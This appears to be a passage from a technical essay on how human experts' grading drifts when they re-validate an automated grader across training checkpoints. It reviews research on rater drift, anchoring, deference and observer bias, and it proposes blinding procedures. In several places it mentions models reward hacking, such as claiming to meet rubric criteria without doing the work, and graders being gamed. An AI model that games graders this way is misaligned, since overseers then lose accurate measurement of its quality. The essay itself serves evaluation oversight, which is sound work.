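Palermo's 2022 study examined changes within a single scoring season, using 644,670 scores from 1,329 raters on responses that also had expert benchmark scores. The average error was about 0.16 points and showed no substantive change over time, although individual raters varied considerably from day to day. Stable differences between raters accounted for only about 3% of the variation in error, compared with 22% for differences between responses. However, Palermo measured only the size of each error, not its direction. A pool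 of raters that went from slightly too lenient to equally too strict could therefore have the same average error throughout, even as its scores for work of the same quality fell.

Random drift matters more when there are fewer raters. Suppose each expert's severity shifts between sessions by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3, independently of the others, and that all of them grade equally many outputs. The average shift of k experts then has a standard deviation of 0.3/√k. This is 0.008 for 1,329 raters, which is too small to notice, but 0.17 for three contracted specialists. With three specialists, a 0.2 increase in the gap between their scores and a grader's would be unremarkable even if the grader were perfectly stable. Having the same three specialists grade more outputs would not reduce this variation.

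To keep scoring consistent, the testing programme also trained its raters on a rubric and sample responses, and required them to reach 70% accuracy on at least one of two ten-response tests before they could start. Supervisors monitored them with benchmark responses, which looked like ordinary ones and made up 5% of the work. A second rater independently scored another 15%. Most of the scoring in Palermo's study also involved short texts and a three-point scale. A specialist judging a long medical answer against many criteria has a harder job, and may do it without any such monitoring. Specialists know their subject far better, which ought to help where the rubric requires technical knowledge, but that doesn't ensure they apply the same cut-off every week.

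Direct comparisons between professional scoring pools and small groups of specialists appear to be lacking. Amengual Pizarro (2004), in *Rater Discrepancy in the Spanish University Entrance Examination*, studied a pool a little closer in size to a small group, with 32 raters who marked ten compositions in each of two sessions. The average scores did not differ significantly between sessions, but the raters differed substantially in harshness and consistency. The stability of a group of three drawn from such a pool could therefore depend on who was in it, and replacing one member could be enough to shift the average.

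### Experts who move together

The calculation above assumed that experts drift independently, but those who work together may not. They discuss difficult outputs, settle disagreements and remember what they decided when a similar output comes up. This improves their agreement, but it can also move the whole group away from the rubric, a problem called consensual drift.

Suppose three experts have severities of −0.3, 0 and 0.3, which average zero. After several meetings, all three adopt the standard of the strictest member, who is also the most persuasive. Their average falls to −0.3 and the gap widens by 0.3, although the grader hasn't changed. The experts also agree with one another more, which developers might well take as proof that the human scores are sound. If the group had adopted the most lenient member's standard, the gap would have narrowed by 0.3, which could have hidden a failing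 grader. If everyone had moved to the middle, the gap would have stayed the same.

Psychologists described this problem in the 1970s, when teams of observers recorded people's behaviour in homes and classrooms. Johnson and Bolstad, and Kent, O'Leary and colleagues, among others, warned that observers who worked together could keep agreeing with each other while the team's use of the behavioural definitions changed. High agreement within a team was therefore poor evidence that its records could be compared with another team's or with its own earlier ones.

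Studies of examinations provide partial evidence of the same process. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated how severe essay raters were in five successive periods and found that their severity drifted towards the mean. The raters were receiving feedback through their table leaders, so conversation among colleagues was not the only possible cause. Some movement towards the mean would also occur by chance, because a rater who looks extreme in one period has often had an unusual run of errors. An Advanced Placement rater writing for Inside Higher Ed had "no doubt" that the group was by then reading "more similarly" than when it first met, though this does not show that the shared standard was the right one.

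Whole teams can differ. *Rater Accuracy and Training Group Effects* (2017) notes that Hoskens and Wilson also found one team that was significantly more severe than the others. The 2017 study examined 567 raters in 110 teams across 22 examinations in England, and found that a rater's accuracy depended significantly on the training group. Palermo reports that teams explained between 8% and 16% of the variation in accuracy in the English study, depending on how supervisors monitored the scoring, but under 1% in Palermo's own data. Standardised training may explain some of that difference, because the American programme used scripted videos to give remote and on-site raters the same lessons.

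Shared drift also weakens the protection that a large pool offers. If the shifts of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, and each expert's shift has a standard deviation of τ, then

standard deviation of the average shift = τ × √((1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k)

With τ at 0.3 and ρ at only 0.1, the figure for 1,329 raters rises from 0.008 to about 0.10. For three experts it rises from 0.17 to 0.19, because independent drift was already a large problem. A group of three would approach the full 0.3 only if its members drifted almost identically, as they might if they discussed every difficult case.

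### Evidence from AI annotation

There is much less evidence about people who judge AI outputs. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesise that sustained stress, for example from reading distressing material, may change what paid raters prefer when they choose the better of two model responses. This task is closer to checkpoint grading than the much simpler photograph annotation in the previous section. They outline a plan for an audit but report no finding of drift. They acknowledge that most of the evidence of such strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and that there is no direct evidence that it shifts preference ratings.

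If a fraction f of the judgments comes from raters under strain, and strain raises the probability of choosing a given kind of response by δ, the overall preference for that response rises by fδ. In one of the proposal's illustrations, f is 0.20 and δ is 0.15, so a response that raters would otherwise choose half of the time wins 53% of its comparisons. If the raters' judgments are also correlated, the developers have less independent information than the number of raters suggests. For example, 1,000 raters in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters. These values are hypothetical, and nobody has directly measured the correlation among such raters.

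Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that strained raters will favour responses that offer immediate emotional acknowledgement and unconditional validation, especially when a user is in distress. Experts who changed in this way would grade reassuring answers more leniently. The gap would then narrow, or stay flat if the grader was over-rewarding the same answers. The most direct test is to check whether a rater's preference for such responses grows with cumulative exposure to the material, but this requires records of individual raters, which companies do not publish.

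## Anchoring on earlier outputs and changes in the criteria

Fatigue and practice can change how an expert grades, regardless of the outputs. The outputs can also shift the expert's standard. This matters particularly in training, where the outputs change in a consistent direction and may shift the expert's standard in the same direction.

Four effects are easy to confuse. In assimilation, a grade moves towards the grades just before it. In contrast, an average output looks worse after strong ones and better after weak ones. In range adjustment, the expert fits the whole scale to the outputs in the session, so the best of them gets the top mark even if it is mediocre. In concept change, the expert's idea of what counts as a fault widens or narrows.

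### Assimilation and contrast

*Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (2017) found assimilation in the marking of a Chinese university entrance examination. Over five days, 88 raters scored 67,500 English essays on a 20-point scale, and a computer distributed the essays at random. The analysis predicted each score from the share of high marks (16 or above) among the rater's previous nine, controlling for the student's results elsewhere in the test. An essay that followed nine high marks scored 1.79 points (40% of a standard deviation) more than one that followed none. Runs of nine were very rare, but having four high marks among the previous nine instead of one still added about 0.6 points. The paper also summarises Attali's 2011 study of a large standardised test, which found the same tendency in professional raters and found that it was weaker when more time passed between ratings.

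The estimated effect of nine high marks ranged across raters from almost nothing to 4.5 points, and it was smaller for more experienced raters. Some of the average effect may be ordinary drift, since a rater who is lenient for a whole afternoon also gives high marks in clusters. However, the study detected no dependence between successive errors.

If experts grade one checkpoint at a time, assimilation should hardly change the session's average, because it pulls the grades towards each other. But it makes each grade less informative about the output's quality. For example, if each grade is 70% the output's own quality and 30% the previous grade, and quality varies at random from one output to the next, the correlation between grade and quality is √(1 − 0.3²), or about 0.95, before any other noise.

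Early experiments on essay marking mostly found contrast effects. In Hales and Tokar (1975), college students gave the same mediocre essays significantly higher scores after poor essays than after good ones. Three experiments in which doctors assessed trainees had similar results. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* (Yeates, Moult and colleagues, 2022) reports that the effect was typically about 0.6 standard deviations and explained more of the variation in scores than examiners' general harshness or leniency did. *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations* suggests that examiners have little insight into their own susceptibility.

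Yeates and colleagues, however, found no contrast effect in a real clinical examination at Keele University. Examiners scored videos of student performances between live students, so the same video followed stronger students for some examiners and weaker ones for others. On a scale from 6 to 27, the videos averaged 19.5 after stronger students and 18.9 after weaker ones. Contrast would have produced the opposite order, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The preceding students were only about three points better or worse than the video on average, which may have been too little to produce the effect.

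Assimilation seems more likely when the items resemble one another and the judges are confident but too tired or unmotivated to compare them closely. Outputs from one checkpoint on similar questions could well be that alike. Contrast is a greater risk when outputs of very different quality appear side by side, as they may in interleaved sessions. The two effects can also occur together. *Sequential Effects in Facial Attractiveness Judgments Using Cross-Classified Models*, by Kramer and Jones, distinguishes the influence of the previous item from that of the previous decision. An expert might find an answer disappointing after an excellent one and still hesitate to give it a much lower mark.

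Contrast between neighbouring outputs also largely cancels out over a session. An average answer loses marks after an excellent one, but the next excellent answer gains marks from following the average one. Near the top of the scale, these effects don't cancel, and neither do random errors, because an expert can't raise a 5. The gap between the average and excellent answers then widens.

### Range adjustment

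Range adjustment can shift a whole session's average. According to the psychologist Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory, from the 1960s, people rate an item partly by its position between the lowest and highest items they have seen, and partly by its rank among all the items seen.

If the first checkpoint's outputs deserve scores from 1 to 4 under the rubric, an output that deserves a 3 lies two-thirds of the way up that range. If the fifth checkpoint's outputs deserve scores from 2 to 5, the same output lies one-third of the way up. An expert who stretched each session's range to fill the 1-to-5 scale would give it 3.7 in the first session and 2.3 in the fifth. An expert who averaged those scores with the rubric's 3 would give it 3.3 and then 2.7.

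If every output improved by one point, the first expert's average score would not change, and the compromising expert's would rise by half a point. This kind of compromise is enough to explain the running example even if the grader is sound, because true quality would rise by 0.8 and the experts' mean by only 0.4.

The evidence from examiners for range adjustment is indirect. In the Keele examination, the same videos averaged 19.9 when examiners saw them among their first eight performances and 18.6 when they saw them later, so the examiners' scoring must have changed. Yeates and colleagues mention an evolving frame of reference as one possible reason, but fatigue is another. The trend across all scores, including those of live students, was not statistically significant.

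The direction of the shift in a training campaign isn't certain either. According to the same review, clinical examiners build a standard from the performances they have seen, especially the early ones. Experts who formed their standard on weak outputs from the first checkpoint might therefore find all later outputs impressive and grade them too leniently, which would narrow the gap or conceal a failing grader.

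A rubric with concrete yes-or-no criteria should limit anchoring on earlier outputs. Whether an answer advises a follow-up visit doesn't depend on how good the other answers are. A grader deciding whether an answer "explains the risks clearly" has much more room to compare it with the others.

### When faults become rarer

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (*Science*, 2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed people a long series of dots that ranged from purple to blue and asked whether each one was blue. For some participants, the researchers gradually reduced the share of dots in the blue half of the range from 50% to 6%. These participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The effect persisted when the researchers warned people about the change or paid them to be consistent. It also appeared when people judged whether faces were threatening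 and whether research proposals were unethical.

Successful training makes bad outputs rarer, so an expert's concept of a fault could widen in the same way. The table below gives invented figures for a fault such as overconfident medical advice. In the last column, experts have begun to count most borderline cases as faults.

| | First session | Fifth session, same standard | Fifth session, wider standard |
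|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly faulty outputs | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| Borderline outputs | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Share of borderline outputs that experts mark as faulty | 1 in 4 | 1 in 4 | 3 in 4 |
| All outputs that experts mark as faulty | 45% | 10% | 20% |

If a grader agreed with the experts on every output in the first session and kept to that standard, it would mark 10% of outputs as faulty in the fifth. The experts would mark 20%, including all those the grader marked. The grader would seem to miss half of all faults, and kappa would fall from 1 to 0.62, although the grader was still applying the original standard correctly. The experts would still report an improvement, from 45% to 20%, but it would be smaller than the real drop to 10%.

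This is an inference that hasn't been tested on checkpoints. The people in the experiments made hundreds of quick judgments in one sitting without a detailed rubric, whereas experts grading checkpoints may have a detailed rubric and may wait weeks between sessions. The judgments of research proposals were the closest to expert grading, but they were much simpler than checking a long medical answer. Experts could also become less strict when an error is rare, because an expert who hasn't seen an invented reference for two sessions may stop checking references.

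Levari and colleagues also found that people narrowed their concept of blue when blue dots became more common. Reward hacking makes some faults more common, such as claiming to satisfy the rubric without doing the work it requires. If experts narrowed their concept of that fault as it spread, they would start to excuse answers that the grader scored too high. The gap between the grader's scores and the experts' could then stay flat while quality fell.

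In a direct test, experts would grade the same borderline outputs in two kinds of session, one where most of the other outputs are faulty and one where few are. Range adjustment could also make the grades differ between sessions, because removing bad outputs changes the range of quality as well as the number of faults. Keeping a few very bad outputs in both sessions would help separate the two explanations.

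### Criteria that change as experts grade

Experts may also add a new criterion, or decide that an existing one means something else. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues called this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They observed nine industry practitioners using EvalGen, a tool that writes automated checks for a language model's outputs and selects the ones that best match the user's grades. The model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had identified and described up to three well-known people or things in each of 100 tweets. The participants had up to 40 minutes with the tool, thought aloud as they worked, and graded outputs with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

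Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they came across a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two of them began by failing any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out those criteria by grading.

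This small qualitative study didn't measure how much the changes would shift an average score. Its participants were also still writing their criteria, whereas experts in a re-validation campaign usually start with a finished rubric. These experts have less opportunity to add criteria, but they can still reinterpret existing ones, as the two participants did with proper nouns.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that more practice would settle the criteria, because participants were adapting them to whatever the model produced. If they are right, each checkpoint that brings new kinds of answer could make the criteria shift again. They compare the participants to teachers who revise a marking scheme when they discover common mistakes, and then regrade the earlier work.

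Later research supports both a favourable and a worrying view of these changes. Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, treat them as useful discovery. In their preliminary study, 12 people with experience of language-model evaluators found criteria gradually as they read outputs. They then built Attune, a scoring system that derives criteria by comparing records, lets the user correct the criteria, and rescores the records so that old and new scores stay on the same scale. Experts would seldom have time to rescore every earlier checkpoint.

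Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, asked specialists and lay users in nutrition and mathematics teaching to write criteria twice, first from the prompt alone and then after reading a model's output. They also had language models write criteria. The criteria changed between the two stages, which supports the finding of Shankar and colleagues. They also became more alike. After reading the output, all three groups based criteria on features of that output. Specialists responded to its errors, which helps if their first list had missed those errors. But criteria may fit a particular flawed output too closely, a risk the paper raises for criteria written by language models. Specialists often wrote their fact-based criteria from the prompt alone, so it makes sense to have them draft the rubric before they see any outputs.

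Whether a changed criterion is a problem depends on what the developers want to know. Suppose a physician notices in the third session that many answers recommend a drug without warning people with kidney disease. Marking those answers down measures quality better, and the developers should use the new scores to decide whether the grader is accurate now. But if the new criterion takes half a point off 40% of answers, the experts' mean falls by 0.2 and the gap between it and the grader's mean widens by the same amount, so the third session's gap can't be compared with the first's.

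Applying the new criterion to a sample of first-session answers would show whether the grader has decayed. If those answers also lacked the warning, the grader had the same flaw from the start and has not decayed. If the early model hardly ever recommended the drug, the grader has decayed, because training has led the model towards answers that the grader misgrades. This check requires the experts to report the new criterion and the developers to record when it came into use. If an expert reinterprets a criterion without reporting it, the change is harder to correct because nobody knows which grades it affected.

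Telling experts to be consistent does not fully solve the problem. One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study twice gave an output a failing grade to stay consistent with earlier grades rather than because it seemed bad. Grading this way keeps the scale steady, but the grade no longer reflects what the expert thinks of the output.

### Showing experts the grader's verdict

Developers can save time by showing experts the grader's verdict and asking them to correct it. The experts then anchor on that verdict, so their grades are no longer an independent check of the grader.

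*Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared labels people gave from scratch with labels they gave after seeing GPT-4o's. TREC is a series of search technology evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In the 2024 track, 45 systems answered questions and cited passages from a large collection of documents. Human judges and GPT-4o decided whether a cited passage gave full, partial or no support to a sentence. On 22 topics, people judged from scratch, and 56% of their 6,742 labels matched GPT-4o's exactly. On 14 other topics, they saw GPT-4o's label first, and 72.1% of their 4,165 labels matched. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.33 on the first set of topics and 0.57 on the second, calculated from the published breakdown of labels.

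The topics were different, so easier material may explain part of the increase, but the details suggest deference to GPT-4o. Cases where GPT-4o chose partial support and the person chose none fell from 15.1% of all judgments to 8.5%. Cases where GPT-4o chose full support and the person chose none hardly changed, at 5.9% and 6.3%. People apparently still corrected what they saw as clear mistakes but accepted more of the doubtful labels. This would be a particular problem with rubric graders, because the most common error Mahmoud and colleagues found was crediting a criterion that the answer only half met.

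A simple model shows how deference inflates agreement. Let p be the agreement when experts work alone, and let a be the probability that an expert accepts a displayed verdict that they would otherwise have rejected. Then

observed agreement = p + a(1 − p)

If the two sets of TREC topics were equally difficult, *a* would be (0.721 − 0.56)/(1 − 0.56), or about 0.37. With that value, a fall in independent agreement from 80% to 60% would appear as one from 87% to 75%. The display would therefore raise measured agreement and make its decline look more than a third smaller.

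The same thing happens with numerical scores. If an expert's final score gives a weight of w to the displayed score and 1 − w to their own judgment, the gap becomes

gap(t) = (1 − w) × (b(t) − s(t))

With w at 0.4, the gap in the running example would grow from 0.06 to 0.30 instead of from 0.1 to 0.5. Changing the procedure during the campaign would be even more confusing. If the developers started displaying scores in the third session, the five gaps would be 0.10, 0.20, 0.18, 0.24 and 0.30, and the grader would seem to stop getting worse for a while.

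Seeing GPT-4o's label may sometimes make an expert more accurate. Thakur and colleagues had an independent person judge 537 of the disagreements between GPT-4o and the human judges from scratch. Where the original judges had worked without seeing GPT-4o's label, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original judge 31%. Some of the original judges had missed supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage, and seeing the label might have led them to notice it. But the check covered only disagreements, so it can't show whether people were right when they accepted GPT-4o's label. Even if they were, labels made with GPT-4o's help can't be used to measure how often GPT-4o agrees with people working alone.

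Experts can get a second opinion without biasing the measurement if they record their own verdict before seeing the grader's. The developers would calculate the gap and the agreement from these initial verdicts, and use any later corrections to improve the rubric or find careless mistakes.

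## Expectations about later checkpoints, and hiding where an output came from

Experts know that training is under way, and they usually know which outputs are newer. This knowledge can affect their grades even when they don't see the grader's score. Medical researchers call this observer bias, in which assessors' hopes or expectations systematically influence what they record.

In a re-validation campaign, the bias can raise or lower the grades of later outputs. An expert who trusts the training expects later outputs to be better and gives them the benefit of the doubt, while one who has read about reward hacking expects them to look better than they are and searches them for tricks.

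Suppose all criteria in a rubric carry equal weight, answers only partly meet a fifth of them, and an expert without expectations credits half of these doubtful cases. A hopeful expert who credits 70% of them in late outputs raises the scores by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. A suspicious expert who credits 30% lowers them by the same amount. The grader's scores do not change, so the gap between grader and expert narrows by 0.04 with the hopeful expert, which could hide grader decay, and widens by as much with the suspicious one, which could be mistaken for decay.

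The biases of hopeful and suspicious experts in the same group may partly cancel out, but they would cancel exactly only by chance. An expert can also change from hopeful to suspicious. If the developers mention after the third session that the gap has widened, the experts may look harder for faults in the fourth, which would widen the gap again.

### Evidence from clinical trials

Clinical trials provide the best measurements of observer bias. In a few trials, two assessors judge the same patients, one who knows which treatment each patient received and one who doesn't. Sixteen such trials, with 2,854 patients, used rating scales that mostly required considerable judgment. The blinded assessors found an average benefit of 0.34 standard deviations. The non-blinded assessors found a benefit 0.23 standard deviations larger, an exaggeration of 68% (95% confidence interval 14% to 230%).

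The difference between the assessors ranged across trials from 1.10 standard deviations in the treatment's favour to 0.14 against it. Some assessors may have overcorrected for their own hopes. Good agreement between assessors did not prevent the bias. The trial with the largest bias used a scale with a reported intraclass correlation (a measure of reliability, with a maximum of 1) of 0.87.

For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers divide the non-blinded assessors' odds ratio by the blinded assessors'. An odds ratio below 1 here means the treatment helped, so the result is below 1 if the non-blinded assessors exaggerated the benefit. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016), a review of research on trial design, reports a result of 0.64 for subjective yes-or-no outcomes.

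By 2025 the evidence had grown to 66 trials with 9,451 patients. In some, blinded and non-blinded assessors judged the same outcome, and in others the organisers divided the patients between a blinded and a non-blinded part. The main analysis pooled 43 of the trials and found a ratio of 0.71, so the non-blinded assessors exaggerated odds ratios by 29% on average (8% to 45%). At that rate, an odds ratio of 0.70 under blinded assessment would appear as 0.50 without blinding. Neither this analysis nor the one of 16 trials found a clear link between the bias and how involved the assessor was in the trial, so hiring outside experts with no stake in the training run may not be enough to prevent the bias.

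In the five-checkpoint example, if experts' scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, a bias of 0.23 standard deviations would make hopeful experts over-score the last checkpoint by 0.23 points relative to the first. A real widening of the gap by 0.4 points would then appear as 0.17. That is less than two standard errors, so the developers could dismiss it as chance.

A much larger study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), found no such bias. It used 142 meta-analyses (pooled analyses of trials on the same medical question) from the Cochrane database of reviews, covering 1,153 trials. To study assessors of subjective outcomes, it compared trials with and without blinded assessors in 46 of the meta-analyses, which included 397 trials. The average ratio of odds ratios was 1.01 (95% credible interval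 0.86 to 1.18). It was 0.94 for the least subjective outcomes and 1.10 for the most subjective. Observer bias would produce the opposite pattern, though these estimates were imprecise.

The results can differ because Moustgaard and colleagues compared different trials, whereas the smaller analyses mainly compared assessors within a trial. Non-blinded trials may also differ from blinded ones in their patients or in how strictly the organisers enforce the treatment. Suppose the true odds ratio is 0.50 in the blinded trials and 0.70 in the non-blinded ones, because the non-blinded trials accept a wider range of patients. If non-blinded assessors exaggerate the effect by 29%, their trials will also show an odds ratio of about 0.50, and the ratio between the two groups will be about 1 despite the bias.

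Moustgaard and colleagues mention this possibility, but they would normally expect poor design to exaggerate the apparent effect of non-blinding, not cancel it. Their result hardly changed when they adjusted separately for several features of the trials, such as size and missing data. The result surprised them, and they still recommend blinding until others have repeated the study. The comparisons within trials have their own weakness, because few trials use two kinds of assessor, and researchers may choose that design where they already fear bias. A later meta-analysis, *The impact of blinding on trial results*, found that trials without blinded assessors may overestimate benefits. It rated the certainty of the evidence as low for comparisons between trials and moderate for comparisons within them.

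The comparisons within trials are more relevant to grading checkpoints. The developers want to know how an expert's grade for an output would change if the expert knew where it came from, and those trials measure something very similar. But the effect could easily be larger or smaller for experts who apply a detailed rubric to text.

### X-rays read in known or hidden order

A series of X-rays of one patient resembles a series of checkpoints more closely than a single trial outcome does. Rheumatoid arthritis damages joints over years, and specialists measure the damage by scoring X-rays of the hands and feet. Landewé and van der Heijde explain in *Radiographic progression in rheumatoid arthritis* that readers score all of a patient's X-rays together because this makes it easier to separate real change from noise. Readers can do this knowing the order of the X-rays, but trials usually hide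 both the order and the treatment from them.

In comparisons published in 1997 and 1999, readers measured more change when they knew the order. They may have noticed real damage they would otherwise have missed, or seen damage because they expected it.

To find out which, Bruynesteyn, van der Heijde and colleagues (2002), in *Detecting radiological changes in rheumatoid arthritis that are considered important*, compared readers' scores with the judgment of an international expert panel. The panel decided whether the damage had progressed enough over a year for a doctor to change the treatment. On the main scoring method, a change had to reach 13.8 points to stand out from measurement error when the order was hidden, but only 5.0 points when readers knew it. Using these thresholds, readers detected 20% of the important changes with the order hidden and 60% with it known. On a second scoring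 method, knowing the order raised the share from 23% to 33%.

Readers who knew the order raised few false alarms, correctly clearing 88% of the unimportant cases with the main method and all of them with the second. Bruynesteyn and colleagues therefore recommended reading trial X-rays in known order. However, a panel asked about progression presumably knows which X-ray came first, so it may have shared the readers' expectation.

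*Chronological reading of radiographs in rheumatoid arthritis increases efficiency*, published in 2014, followed 62 patients for 11 years. Two experienced readers scored X-rays from five points in time, in both known and random order. Damage increased by an average of 3.8 points a year, and knowing the order added 0.4 points a year to the measured rate. It also lowered the standard error of that rate from 0.35 to 0.30. The number of patients a trial needs is proportional to the square of the standard error, and (0.30/0.35)² is 0.73, so a trial would need over 25% fewer patients. The paper concludes that the added progression is small and that known order is preferable.

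Part of the dispute is whether this added precision is real. Readers who expect steady damage may adjust their scores to fit, which makes the measured rates more alike without making them more accurate. People who favor hiding the order accept that it makes readings less sensitive, but value its protection against bias. Knowing the order helps most when readers' expectations are right. Arthritic joints rarely healed in the past, so a reader could safely treat apparent healing as an error. Newer drugs may allow some repair, which makes that assumption riskier.

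A trial can tolerate biased readings if the bias is the same in every treatment group. *Is detection of disease-modifying osteoarthritis drug treatment more effective* (2024) compared two readings of knee scans from 352 participants in a trial of sprifermin, a drug intended to protect cartilage. The same operators measured how cartilage thickness changed over two years, once with the order of the scans hidden and once knowing which scan was the baseline.

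| Average change in cartilage thickness over two years | Order hidden | Baseline known |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | −11 µm | −46 µm |
| Highest dose, every six months | +30 µm | −2 µm |
| Estimated benefit of the drug | 40 µm | 44 µm |

The estimated benefit was nearly the same in the two readings, because both groups shifted in the same direction by similar amounts. But the drug appeared to thicken the cartilage when the order was hidden, and only to prevent cartilage loss when the baseline was known. The operators did the second reading about three years after the first, so rater drift could explain part of the shift.

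A re-validation campaign normally has no placebo group. The developers want to measure how the grader's and experts' scores diverge over time, and expectations about later checkpoints bias that measurement. They also don't know in advance whether quality is rising or falling. The case for telling experts the order is therefore much weaker for checkpoints than for arthritis trials. It would be stronger if the developers were comparing two training runs at the same checkpoints and the experts did not know which run an output came from, because the bias would then largely cancel.

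Showing experts two checkpoints' unlabeled answers to the same question side by side hides which checkpoint came later and keeps much of the advantage of direct comparison. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* used this design to compare the original model with the trained one. A majority of the three human annotators preferred the trained model's answer on 76 questions and the original model's on 61, with 13 ties. That lead is small enough that it could be due to chance.

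### How labels change preferences for text

In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) tested whether a label changes what people think of a text. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, chose between a text by a person and one by a language model. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw the labels "Human Generated" and "AI Generated" swapped. The experiment collected 16,200 judgments.

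| Share preferring the text a person wrote | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased encyclopedia introductions | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| News summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Persuasive writing | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

Without labels, workers slightly preferred the language model's texts. Swapping correct labels for false ones shifted preferences by 32 to 37 percentage points. Workers who saw no labels could hardly tell the texts apart, guessing the source wrongly 50% of the time for rephrasing and persuasion and 43% of the time for summaries.

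Non-specialists made these choices quickly and without a detailed rubric, so the figures probably overstate how much a label would affect an expert checking specific criteria. The labels also distinguished people from machines rather than early checkpoints from late ones. No published study appears to have tested checkpoint labels on experts. Developers could do so with a few hundred outputs from outside the campaign, by telling some experts the true checkpoint, some a false one and some nothing. Comparing the grades for the same outputs would show how strongly the experts' expectations affect their grading, and in which direction.

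### A blinding procedure for checkpoints

If experts grade with a bias, developers may not be able to remove it later. The review *Blinding in Clinical Trials* warns that no statistical technique reliably corrects for bias caused by a lack of blinding. Even regrading old outputs will not reveal the experts' expectations about later checkpoints if they can tell which outputs are old. The procedure below adapts methods from medical research and language model evaluations.

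1. One member of staff, the key-holder, collects the outputs and gives each a random code. The codes should not run in sequence, and an output that comes back for regrading needs a new one.
2. The key-holder removes dates, batch names, model names and training steps, including those in file names and web links.
3. Every output appears in the same font and layout, on the same screen, with the same question set throughout the campaign. New questions in the fifth session would show which outputs are new.
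4. Only the key-holder can see which code belongs to which checkpoint. People who brief the experts or answer their questions do not have access until the grades are final.
5. The experts see no reward curves, no results from earlier sessions and no verdicts from the grader or from each other.
6. The experts receive the same neutral briefing each time, which says that the outputs come from several versions of a model and makes no prediction about which are better.

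The use of new codes comes from a study of hip X-rays, *Reproducibility and sensitivity to change of various methods*. Two readers measured each set of X-rays twice, at least 15 days apart. The sets had different codes each time so that the readers would not recognise them, and random letters replaced the dates.

*Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026) gives a good example of what to hide in a language model evaluation. Two people each rated 528 items without seeing the model's identity or configuration, the automatic scores, the action the model was supposed to take, or each other's labels. They discussed disagreements only after grading independently.

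Who prepares the outputs also matters. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), each participant put 62 questions to ten models, saved the 620 responses without identifying information, and later rated them with the models' names hidden. But because the participants had collected the responses themselves, they may have remembered which model gave a striking answer. An expert who helps run a checkpoint in the morning and grades its outputs in the afternoon has the same problem.

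If each session contains outputs from only one checkpoint, experts can identify the checkpoint from the session's date, even if the outputs are labeled only with codes. Blinding therefore depends on mixing checkpoints within a session (interleaving).

### Clues in length and style

Even if codes perfectly hide the checkpoint's label, the text itself may reveal which checkpoint wrote it. Suppose answers average 300 words at an early checkpoint and 450 at a late one, with a standard deviation of 150 at both. An expert who guesses "late" for every answer over 375 words will be right 69% of the time. Headings, stock phrases and closing summaries can be just as revealing, particularly if the grader rewards them.

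Hiding names also does not remove a preference for the style itself. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight language models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers with the names hidden. On average, each model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models placed it. Revealing the names in a subset of the questions reduced this bias by 0.094 positions. People may behave differently from language models, but an expert who has come to like or dislike the style of late outputs would also keep that preference under blinding.

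Developers could try to remove the clues by cutting answers to the same length, deleting headings or having another language model rewrite everything in one style. These edits can also remove what the experts are supposed to grade. If training has made answers wordier and less accurate, as happened with the strong grader in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, shortening them would hide the wordiness and might cut out some of the errors. A language model that rewrites an answer may also correct mistakes or introduce new ones.

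Standardising only what the display adds, such as fonts and spacing, is safer than changing the model's own words or structure. If the rubric separates content from presentation, the experts could grade content on a plain-text copy, then grade presentation on the original. The wording would still contain clues about where the output came from.

### Testing whether the blinding worked

Developers can find out how well the blinding worked by asking experts to guess. After the grading is finished, each expert says whether an output came from an early or a late checkpoint. Asking sooner would encourage the experts to think about it while they grade. With equal numbers of early and late outputs, a simple index is

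blinding index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all guesses

The index is 0 when the experts do no better than chance and 1 when they are always right. If they are right about 120 of 200 outputs, the index is (120 − 80)/200 = 0.2. Random guessing would get 120 or more right only about 3 times in 1,000, so the experts have probably picked up some clue. The index's 95% confidence interval is about 0.06 to 0.34. With only 20 guesses, the standard error would be about 0.22, too large for the test to be useful.

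The index also gives a rough idea of how much bias remains. Let h be the amount that an expert adds to the score of an output they believe to be late. If the expert says "late" for a share a of the late outputs and a share c of the early ones, the late outputs gain ha on average and the early ones gain hc. The bias in the comparison is therefore

remaining bias = h × (a − c)

With equal numbers of early and late outputs, a − c is the blinding index. If h is 0.23 points, as in the calculation based on clinical trials, an index of 0.2 leaves a bias of about 0.05 points, so imperfect blinding is still well worth having. The remaining bias may be smaller still, because an expert who is unsure of a guess will probably act on it less.

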